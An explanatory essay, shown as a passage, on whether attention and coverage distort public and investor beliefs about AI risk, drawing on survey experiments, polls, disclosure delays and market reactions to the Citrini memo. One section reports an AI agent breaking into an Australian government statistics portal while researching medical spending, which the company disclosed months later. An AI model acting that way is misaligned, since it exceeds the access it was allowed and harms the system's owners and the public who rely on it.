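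Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance. Unlike us, she could have seen humanity die out. But she has the same evidence about volcanoes as we do, so her estimate should match ours.

This seems right, though Thomas acknowledges that it depends on a disputed philosophical question about when people should match their beliefs to known chances if those chances also affect how many observers exist. Someone who answers that question differently could still defend a version of the original argument.

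This dispute hardly matters for AI, because the record is too short to be much evidence either way. If AI had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, we would still have had a 96% chance of surviving the four years since ChatGPT's release. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years, which is strong evidence against frequent natural extinctions. According to a calculation that Thomas discusses, surviving that long is a million times more likely if the yearly risk is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. But AI did not exist for nearly all of that time, so our long survival is little evidence about the risk from AI. People who are reassured because AI has not killed us yet are reading too much into a few years of survival, which is a simpler mistake than the one Ćirković and colleagues described.

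### Looking away

People sometimes avoid information because they expect it to be unpleasant. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) studied this in *The ostrich effect* using investors, who learn from the news whether the market is up or down and then choose whether to check their own accounts. The investors checked less often when markets were flat or falling than when they were rising. A 1% rise in the market over the previous few days increased daily logins by 5% to 6% in the American data, but by only 1% in the Swedish data.

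Later research with American accounts supports the finding. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) found that logins fell by 9.5% after market declines. Investors also seem to enjoy going back to good news. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) found that investors paid disproportionate attention to good news they already knew about their stocks.

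But Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014), in *The Meerkat Effect*, found nearly the opposite in Britain. The 617 Barclays Wealth Management clients they followed from 2004 to 2009 logged in more after both large gains and large losses, even on weekends, when they couldn't trade. These clients were unusually active, since Barclays invited only people who made more than one trade a year, while many of the American and Swedish investors were saving for retirement. People who follow a subject closely may watch bad news more carefully, while others look away. If AI is similar, safety researchers and casual readers could react to the same warning in opposite ways.

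It is also unclear whether looking away makes people underestimate a risk. In Karlsson and colleagues' model, an investor who hears that the market has fallen already expects to have lost money. Their account balance may be better or worse than they expect, but on average it matches their expectation, so not looking makes their estimate less precise without making it more optimistic. Similarly, someone who reads a frightening headline about AI but skips the article could still estimate the risk about right, or overestimate it if the article would have reassured them. To underestimate the risk, they would also have to forget the headline or convince themselves that what they haven't read can't be very bad.

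All this seems to conflict with the evidence that bad news gets more clicks, but the investors were learning about their own money, while most bad news is about strangers. Human extinction would affect the reader as well as strangers, so it is hard to say whether people would avoid news about it or click on it.

### Late disclosure

Even a reader who looks at everything can only react to what others disclose. S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki tested in 2009 whether company managers hold back bad news. They reasoned that if managers release good news early and save up bad news until they can't hide it, share prices should move more on bad announcements than on good ones. They found this pattern and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. The evidence is indirect, since prices could also move more on bad news because it is more informative or because investors overreact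 to it.

A case from 2026 shows how long the public can wait for news about AI. On June 19 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance system, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

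| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*).

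Concealment does not explain the whole delay, because OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs and may not have known about the breach for most of the first 54 days. It knew for at least the next 29 days. The email then went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the government took nine more days to tell the prime minister's office. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

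A delay like this makes a lack of reported incidents weaker evidence of safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious incident has a 40% chance of happening in any three months if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 10% chance if it is not. If companies reported every incident at once, three months without a report would lower a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 3.4%. If they reported only half of the incidents in time, the same three months should lower it only to 4.2%. A forecaster who didn't know about the delays would be slightly too optimistic.

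The error also shrinks once the incidents become public. If every incident were disclosed three months late, the public would always be three months behind, which matters more when AI is changing quickly. Incidents that companies never find or never disclose are more worrying, and no one outside the companies can count them.

### Spending against regulation

Parts of the technology industry have spent heavily to prevent strict AI laws. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said early in 2026 that it had raised $125 million. It supports candidates who favor light national rules and opposes some who have written stricter ones.

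This money could lower estimates of AI risk if it paid for messages that the technology is safe, or if politicians stopped talking about the danger for fear of attracting a well-funded opponent. Voters who then heard fewer warnings might conclude that there was less to worry about. But a campaign can also defeat a candidate with advertisements about immigration or taxes, which would affect AI policy without changing what anyone believes about AI. No study seems to have measured whether the spending changed voters' estimates of the risk, and polls in 2026 still found most Americans worried.

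The other side has money too. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, and wealthy donors have funded research and advocacy on extinction risk for years. Those who want light regulation seem to have more to spend on elections, but an advertisement may do less to change beliefs than a resignation letter that millions of people read for free.

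### Right probability, wrong priority

People can estimate a risk accurately and still neglect it. Huw Price argues against such neglect, saying that a grave enough outcome deserves attention even at a low probability. Price draws a comparison with the different standards used in hospitals and courts. Emergency rooms treat many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Since wrongly dismissing a danger to the whole species would be the worst error of all, Price thinks people who want to set AI risk aside should have to meet a much higher standard of proof than those who want to take it seriously.

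His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, and the night before the launch they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first. Then a NASA official asked, "When do you want me to launch — next April?" and the managers gave in. NASA management said it aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. So NASA's leaders may have underestimated the risk as well as having the wrong priorities.

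An obvious objection is that this reasoning would justify taking any alarming story seriously. If a crank said that a physics experiment would destroy the Earth, he would only have to persuade people that there was a one-in-a-million chance he was right, and the risk would be ten times the limit that Price borrows from aviation. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. It is also hard to see how anyone could show that a new technology is safe enough. Yudkowsky warns that when experts without solid data call something a million to one, the true odds are probably closer to 20 to one.

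Yudkowsky points out that NASA could not have prevented the *Challenger* disaster just by listening to the warning about the seals, because nobody knew in advance that this warning was the one that mattered. NASA would have had to act on every warning that seemed equally serious. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* recommends, as a partial solution, looking for other dangers with at least as much expected harm before spending heavily on an unlikely one.

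Price concedes that the objection is reasonable but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because leading scientists in the field have raised the alarm and the probabilities they give are far from tiny. This is a good answer to the charge that AI risk is no better than a crank's story. But his argument then depends on the experts' probabilities, which critics think attention and social pressure have inflated.

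Even a large exaggeration would make no difference to Price, since the corrected figure would still be far above his limit. Exaggeration matters much more when deciding how much to spend and what to give up, because a 0.1% risk justifies far less than a 5% one.

The Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues seem to disagree with Price mainly about priorities. Convincing them that the chance of extinction was 10% would double their median estimate, but that would still be far below the 30% they required before treating it as a top priority.

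## Do warnings about AI change what the public believes?

People who read a few headlines about AI catastrophe rate the danger slightly higher immediately afterward. Americans also worry more about AI than they did a few years ago, but it is hard to tell how much of that comes from the warnings and how much from AI itself.

### Experiments with headlines

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which tested the complaint that talk of apocalypse distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

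Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not in style.

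Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in the same survey. There were three kinds of rating:

- Capability meant how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- Likelihood meant how likely the outcome was within the next ten years.
- Impact meant how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The existential-risk headlines raised the capability rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The average would change by about as much if a quarter of the readers moved up one step and the rest did not move. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rating rose by 0.31. That is about half as much relative to the length of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction was needed because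 Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, three or four would probably look significant by chance.

Someone could become convinced that AI is capable of wiping out humanity and still think it almost certainly won't. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi suspected that their question mixed up different judgments, so they added separate ratings of likelihood and impact. But all the effects they describe for existential risk are on perceived capability. Their experiments therefore show that warnings can make AI seem more dangerous, but not that warnings raise people's estimates of the chance of extinction.

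People still worried more about present harms. In the third experiment, even after reading about existential threats, participants rated existential risks well below immediate risks for both capability and likelihood, but rated the impact of the two about equally. The equal impact ratings are strange if participants took "existential" literally, but they fit the finding by Coleman and colleagues that people do not set priorities by multiplying a harm's probability by its size.

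The second experiment came closest to showing distraction, with existential-risk headlines lowering the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. The drop just missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that this counts against distraction in individual readers but leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts research funding or regulators' attention. Survey participants don't have to choose between the two concerns, but a lawmaker with time for only one AI bill does.

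### Scale and persistence

Five extinction headlines in one sitting is a large dose, given how rarely articles about AI mentioned existential risk between 2022 and 2024.

People also respond differently when they can't easily ignore a message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

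People come across everyday news while doing something else, which makes it more like the covert chatbot, while an experiment that shows people headlines is more like the open conversation. If this comparison holds, the effect of an ordinary week's news is probably smaller than Hoes and Gilardi measured. But the comparison is loose, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up and then argue against an opinion the person already held. The warnings of September 2026 were hard to miss, and many people who saw them may have had no firm opinion about AI and extinction.

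Persuasion also fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterward, but by 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up. If the effect of their headlines faded as fast as the AI's, the 0.28-point increase would shrink to about 0.04. The effects of real warnings may last longer because people hear them repeatedly.

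### Do catastrophic messages make people act?

Even if a warning convinces people, it may not lead them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They work for organizations that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they have no obvious reason to play down the danger.

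Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last overall. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth, so the paper's abstract exaggerates when it calls it the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group.

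The test measured which messages people found compelling relative to the others, not whether anyone signed a petition or called a politician. It also had only three messages per theme, so one bad message could drag down a theme's score. Mental health scored low mostly because of a single line about AI as a therapist. Although the jobs messages scored highest, people in focus groups rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

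Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. This suggests that a concrete tragedy can interest people in regulation more than an abstract warning does, although the news might have prompted the searches for other reasons.

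Trippenbach and colleagues draw on earlier psychological research to explain this, arguing that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. Their message test can't distinguish between these explanations, or rule out the simpler one that participants thought extinction was unlikely.

They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they say did influence public opinion and policy. They reply that nuclear war was less abstract, since everyone knew about Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is plausible, but it weakens the claim about death, because if people simply rejected reminders of mortality, the film should have failed too.

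These findings are consistent with Hoes and Gilardi, because a reader can rate extinction as slightly more plausible after a warning and still find a message about jobs more compelling.

### What the polls found

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

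Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before that month's warnings, so the warnings may not explain why a majority held this view. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), an article in Tech Newsday, reported that 71% said so in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. The two pollsters used different samples and questions, so the difference between their results doesn't mean that the share fell.

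Four of the five surveys in Roser's comparison finished before September, and they found that Americans were more negative than positive about AI well before Coxon resigned. Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random. Panels that anyone can join can be badly biased. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while a Pew survey with a random sample found 3%.

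In a Quinnipiac University Poll in September, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser reasonably infers that most Americans believe there is a risk, but the pollsters asked only whether future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, so the risk people have in mind could be tiny.

When asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Stories about AI systems escaping human control had evidently not persuaded most of them that autonomous AI was the greater danger.

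Attitudes toward AI are often more positive outside the United States. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

### The same question before and after

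To learn whether warnings changed anyone's mind, pollsters have to ask the same question before and after a burst of warnings. Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable surveys about AI are rare. The longest series on extinction comes from YouGov, which published its latest results in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Gallup (2026) has repeated a question about jobs, and Quinnipiac has repeated one about harm in daily life.

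| Pollster | Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity (conservatives) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| Gallup | AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

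The Quinnipiac question is the best test of whether the September warnings changed public opinion, because the pollster asked it six months before them and again shortly after. The answers barely moved. But the question is about daily life, and a person who had just become terrified of extinction might still expect AI to be useful at work.

The YouGov question is about the right subject, but the two polls in the table are three years apart, and concern was already rising before the latest warnings. In a late 2024 YouGov survey, reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of all Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, and YouGov found an increase during 2025.

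The amount of coverage does not easily explain the difference between liberals and conservatives. Between 2022 and 2024, only liberals became more worried, even though right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones in their articles about AI's harms. Party loyalty may be a better explanation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared losing ground to China. Conservatives who trust him may have discounted warnings that alarmed liberals.

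In Gallup's data, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. Many people that age are looking for their first serious job, so they may be reacting to their own and their friends' experiences as well as to the news.

### Separating coverage from events

Coverage of AI and worry about AI grew together, but the coverage may not have caused the worry. Over the same period, AI systems became more capable and caused more serious incidents. Both changes could have made people worry and given journalists more to write about.

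A simple model shows how misleading the correlation can be. Suppose worry (W) depends on events (E) and on articles (C), and journalists write k articles about each event:

$$W = aE + bC, \qquad C = kE$$

Here a is the effect of an event that people would feel without any articles, for example because they use AI at work or hear about it from colleagues, and b is the effect of an article. Substituting C/k for E gives:

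$$W = \left(b + \frac{a}{k}\right)C$$

If each event directly raises worry by 2 points and also leads to 100 articles, worry will rise by 2 points for every 100 articles even if the articles have no effect (b = 0). A researcher who had only the number of articles and the poll results would wrongly attribute the whole rise to the articles.

Pew recorded most of its increase in American concern about AI between 2022 and 2023, when news coverage of AI multiplied and hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement. ChatGPT was also released in this period, and millions of people used a chatbot that could write an essay for the first time, which may also have raised concern. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that talk of extinction created the excitement and investment around AI. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT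 increased interest and investment, which then made people worry about existential risk.

The public can also influence the press. Editors who see that worried readers click on AI stories will publish more of them.

Comparisons between countries don't settle whether the news shapes opinion about AI. North American news is unusually negative about AI, and North Americans are unusually nervous about it. But Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that in Gallup's polling, people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Gloomy news, personal experience of AI and a comfortable life that people fear losing could each explain the difference between countries.

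A survey already under way when an unexpected warning made the news would give better evidence. Researchers could compare people interviewed the day before with similar people interviewed the day after, since AI itself would hardly have changed in between. Most surveys after Coxon's resignation lack such a baseline. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), for instance, reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, but a figure from after the warnings can't show how many would have said so a week earlier.

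Even a sudden jump in worry would not prove distortion, because a warning can contain real information. Most people can learn about an AI system breaking into a government website only from the news, so coverage has to affect their beliefs for those beliefs to be accurate. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would need incidents of similar seriousness that received very different amounts of coverage, perhaps because one happened during an election or a war. If people became much more worried after the heavily covered incident, the danger itself would hardly justify the difference.

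## Do stock markets overreact to bad news about AI?

Bad news about AI has repeatedly caused share prices to fall sharply, but good news has also caused sharp rises, and it is hard to show that investors overreacted to either. Selling in a panic costs money, so investors have more reason to be careful than people who click on gloomy headlines. But share prices reflect how investors expect AI to affect company profits, which may differ from how it will affect everyone else.

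### What finance research predicts

*Stock Market Overreaction to Bad News in Good Times* (Veronesi, 1999) explains why even rational investors might react strongly to bad news. In the model, the economy is in either a good or a bad state, and investors infer which from company dividends. When they are confident that times are good, bad news lowers the profits they expect and makes them less certain about the state of the economy. Because they dislike uncertainty, the price falls for both reasons. In bad times, good news raises expected profits but also makes investors less certain, so the price rises less than it otherwise would.

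Suppose, using invented numbers, that a share is worth \$100 in the good state and \$50 in the bad one, and that investors pay less when they are unsure which state they are in. If p is the probability of the good state, the price might be:

$$\text{price} = 50 + 50p - 40p(1-p)$$

If bad news lowers p from 95% to 80%, the share's expected value falls by \$7.50, but its price falls by \$12. If good news raises p from 5% to 20%, the expected value rises by \$7.50, but the price rises by only \$3.

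In *Bad News Travels Slowly*, Hong, Lim and Stein (2000) found signs that stock markets underreact to bad news. Shares that have done badly tend to keep doing badly for some months, especially if few analysts follow the company. The economists inferred that managers publicize good news themselves, while bad news gets out slowly unless outsiders are looking for it.

These findings are compatible because Veronesi's model is about the whole market, while the bad news that travels slowly is mostly about obscure companies. AI news often concerns Nvidia or Visa, which many analysts follow closely, so investors are unlikely to miss it.

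Attention doesn't always push prices down. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean found in 2008 that individual investors tend to buy shares that are in the news, even after the shares have fallen sharply in a day. These investors can buy any company's shares but mostly sell only those they already own.

### The reversal test

If investors overreact to bad news, the price should later recover on average. If they underreact, it should keep falling. Researchers can test this by collecting many episodes and estimating:

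$$\text{later return} = a + b \times \text{initial return}$$

A negative b means prices tend to reverse, which suggests overreaction, and a positive b suggests underreaction. Showing that investors overreact more to bad news than to good would require b to be more negative after bad news than after equally informative good news.

In Paul Tetlock's 2007 study of a *Wall Street Journal* column about the stock market, share prices tended to fall the day after an unusually pessimistic column and then recover, so the pessimism apparently contained little new information about companies.

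But a recovery doesn't prove that investors made a mistake. In the example above, someone who buys the share after the bad news pays \$83.60 for an expected value of \$90. The average gain of \$6.40 is payment for accepting the uncertainty, so some reversal would occur even if investors were rational.

Researchers can also learn very little from a single episode. If a share moves by about 2% on a typical day, its random moves over 60 trading days add up to about 15% (2% times the square root of 60). If a scare wrongly took 5% off the price, researchers would need roughly 40 separate scares to distinguish the recovery from chance.

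### The Citrini memo

The best-known AI scare on Wall Street began on Sunday, February 22, 2026, when Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Citrini and Alap Shah, who runs a hedge fund, wrote this AI doom claim about economic collapse as a memo from June 2028 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the story, AI works as well as its supporters hope. Companies replace office workers and spend the savings on more AI. Laid-off workers buy less, so other companies lose sales and replace more of their own staff. AI shopping agents find cheaper alternatives to DoorDash, the food delivery company, and avoid the fees that Mastercard and American Express depend on. Software companies default on their loans, and lenders start to doubt the \$13 trillion mortgage market. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large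 American companies falls 38% from its October 2026 peak.

The social media post that introduced the memo got 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which covers 30 large companies, fell 1.7%.

Several companies in the memo did much worse. The Edge Singapore reported that DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone each lost at least 6%, while Uber, Visa and several others lost at least 4%. In *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini’s AI Scenario?*, Prof G Media wrote that the memo erased \$300 billion in market value. It also reported that Shah had confirmed his fund was betting against companies it expected AI to disrupt, so he stood to gain if their shares fell.

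Even if the memo caused the market's whole decline, investors need not have found it very convincing. In the story, the S&P 500 peaks near 8,000, so a 38% fall would take it to about 4,960, or 28% below its level in February 2026. If investors otherwise expected the index to hold its value, raising their probability of the crash by less than four percentage points would justify a 1% fall. That increase could be even smaller if the memo also made them less certain, as in Veronesi's model.

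### Other causes that day

On the Saturday before the fall, President Trump raised a new global tariff from 10% to 15%. The Associated Press story published by PBS (2026) mentioned tariffs before AI in its account of Monday's losses. Early on Monday, Edwards (2026) reported in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up* that S&P 500 futures were already down 0.22%, and blamed tariffs. But investors could already read the memo by then, so the timing doesn't separate the effect of the tariffs from that of the memo.

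That day, Anthropic also announced a tool for working with COBOL, an old programming language that banks still use widely. IBM, whose mainframes run much of this software, fell 13% in its worst day since 2000. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* mentioned the tool and the tariffs, and noted that share prices were already very high. The S&P 500 had recently traded at more than 40 times its average inflation-adjusted profits over ten years. Veronesi's model would predict a strong reaction to bad news when investors are that optimistic.

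Investors were selling shares of companies that AI might harm even before the memo appeared. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on February 12, more than it did after the memo.

The memo's effect could also have been larger than Monday's 1% fall. Other news can offset a scare as well as add to it, and unrelated good news may have kept the market from falling further. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) makes this point about two other AI scares.

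The losses of particular companies are better evidence that the memo mattered. A tariff on imports should not hurt Visa or DoorDash much more than it hurts manufacturers. But journalists may have concentrated on the companies whose shares fell furthest. A fair test would include every company in the memo and similar companies that Citrini left out.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the causes. The paper proposes measuring how Anthropic's COBOL news affected 31 companies from the trading day before February 24 to the day after, so its main measurement includes the losses of February 23. Its group of financial companies with old computer systems includes American Express and Capital One, which Citrini had written about the day before. The paper suggests that such companies might gain from cheaper software upgrades, which makes the COBOL tool an odd explanation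 for their losses.

### Did the memo contain any news?

Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, objected that the memo contained no new facts and got its economics wrong. He argued that if AI makes companies more productive, prices fall and people can afford more, so spending should rise elsewhere in the economy. AI could cause a recession if the losers were so deeply in debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but Krugman saw no evidence for that. Citrini did consider this possibility, and bad loans and mortgages are central to the second half of its story, so the dispute is partly about how much debt the losers would have.

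Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. He thought the play caused panic because the Depression and the threat of war had already made Americans nervous. In February 2026, investors were also worried, about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers greatly exaggerated the 1938 panic, and coverage of the 2026 reaction may have been exaggerated too.

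*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes a longer rebuttal by the trading firm Citadel Securities. The firm said that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. It also argued that replacing office workers quickly would require far more computing power, which would raise the price of computing until some people were cheaper than machines. The job figures are weak evidence against a story set mostly in 2027 and 2028, but the argument about computing costs challenges the memo's claim that nothing would naturally slow the layoffs.

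Citadel also argued that higher productivity raises real incomes. Lichtenberg mentions a counterexample, Engels' pause, when British output per person grew during the Industrial Revolution while wages stagnated. If the same happens with AI, workers could wait decades to benefit, though stagnant wages are a much smaller problem than the collapse in the memo.

A memo with no new facts can still move prices for a good reason if it draws investors' attention to facts they had neglected. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* cites a Goldman Sachs finding that 70% of S&P 500 companies had mentioned AI on earnings calls, but only two had quantified its effect. Investors may therefore have been guessing at that effect. A vivid story could have reminded them of a real danger or made an unlikely one easier to imagine, and the first day's change in share prices would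 look the same either way.

### Did prices recover?

*The AI love-hate trade roars* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 regained nearly three-quarters of its loss on Tuesday, February 24. The companies at the center of the scare recovered less. The table combines Choe's figures with figures for a software fund from *Stock Market Update* and for credit card companies from Jaupi's *Credit Card Stocks Fall After Citrini AI Report* and AssetMarketCap, a market data site. The card companies' Tuesday figures are from the afternoon, before the market closed.

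| | February 23 | February 24 | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.0% | +0.8% | Nearly 75% |
| Dow | −1.7% | +0.8% | 45% |
| Software fund | −5.0% | +1.9% | 36% |
| IBM | −13.1% | +2.7% | 18% |
| Capital One | −8% | +4% | 46% |
| Mastercard | −6.3% | +0.5% | 7% |
| Visa | −4.4% | 0% | None |

Much of Tuesday's rise seems to have come from new information. The chipmaker AMD gained 8.8% after announcing a large deal with Meta. Anthropic presented new business tools that worked with existing software, which suggested that AI might help some software companies instead of replacing them. Shares in FactSet, which supplies data to one of the tools, rose 5.9%. If investors had simply decided overnight that they had overreacted, the companies in the memo should have recovered the most.

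Software shares fell further over the following weeks. On April 10 the fund in the table, which tracks the American software industry, closed at its lowest level since November 2023, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). But it gained 21% in May, its best month since October 2001, according to *Software stocks wrap up best month since 2001*. In its second-quarter review, BMO Capital Markets (2026) found that the fund was 10% higher than at the start of the Iran war on February 28, which more than made up for the loss on the day after the memo.

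The result of the reversal test therefore depends on the date chosen. After seven weeks, investors seemed to have underreacted to the threat from AI, but a few months later they seemed to have overreacted. The recovery was partly due to news that nobody could have known in February, including strong results from the software companies Snowflake and Okta. Because the fund holds software companies, it is also a poor guide to what happened to card companies and DoorDash.

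Schwab Network describes a longer cycle, in which the fund fell about 37% from its record in September 2025 to its low in April, then rose nearly 50%, to within about 7% of the record. If the market was wrong to price the fund so low, the error began months before the memo and was much larger than the price move on February 23.

### The optimistic companion piece

Michael Bloch's essay *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (2026) answered Citrini in the same format but reached the opposite conclusion. It imagined unemployment at 3.1% and the S&P 500 above 12,000 in June 2028. In this scenario, workers who lose their jobs start businesses, and AI makes services so cheap that ordinary households become richer even though their wages hardly rise.

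The two essays look like a natural experiment on attention asymmetry, since one is bad news about AI and the other is matching good news. The index falls about 28% from its February 2026 level in Citrini's story and rises about 74% in Bloch's. If investors found both stories equally believable, and stories about AI moved prices only according to how much they changed expected share values, Bloch's should have moved the market more.

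But the essays differ in too many other ways. Citrini published first and already had a large following among investors, while Bloch wrote a reply that made most sense to people who had heard of the original. High share prices also suggest that investors already expected AI to go well. Bloch's story may have told them little they didn't already believe, so a weaker reaction to it could be rational.

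Some companies suffer similar setbacks in both essays. DoorDash loses most of its pricing power in both, and Mastercard's shares fall 9% after the same disappointing report, although they later reach new highs in Bloch's version. Even an investor who fully believed the optimistic essay would have had a reason to sell DoorDash.

A better experiment would use many pairs of essays, one optimistic and one pessimistic, with both essays in a pair by the same author and a coin toss deciding which came out first. Researchers would then compare the essays' views, press coverage and price changes. Without such pairs, even a huge difference between Citrini's audience and Bloch's might only show that Citrini had more subscribers.

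### Sharp rises, and what counts as good news

Investors can react just as suddenly to good news. In April, Oracle's shares rose nearly 13% in a day as fears about AI eased, and ServiceNow, HubSpot and Workday each gained about 7%, according to Wealth Professional's *Oracle leads software stock rebound as AI fears ease* (2026). These gains are about as large as many of the losses after the memo. Some of the April rise may have corrected earlier panic, so the gains don't show that investors treat good and bad news equally. But they are evidence against the idea that only bad news about AI moves prices.

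Shares in the payments company Block rose even more, gaining 25% in the week after the memo. That week Block said it would lay off 40% of its employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI. This was good news for shareholders but not for anyone worried about mass unemployment, since it was the kind of event Citrini had warned about. A share price can therefore rise while evidence of harm grows.

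Nvidia's shares lost 17% between January 24 and January 27, 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and powerful AI model. The release was good news for people who wanted to use AI, but investors concluded that companies might need fewer expensive chips. Taboga notes that demand for chips grew instead, because cheaper AI led people to use more of it. Nvidia's revenue rose from \$44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to \$82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

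This is stronger evidence of overreaction than the Citrini case, because the specific thing investors feared didn't happen. But it is still one case, and investors in January 2025 could reasonably have thought that demand might fall.

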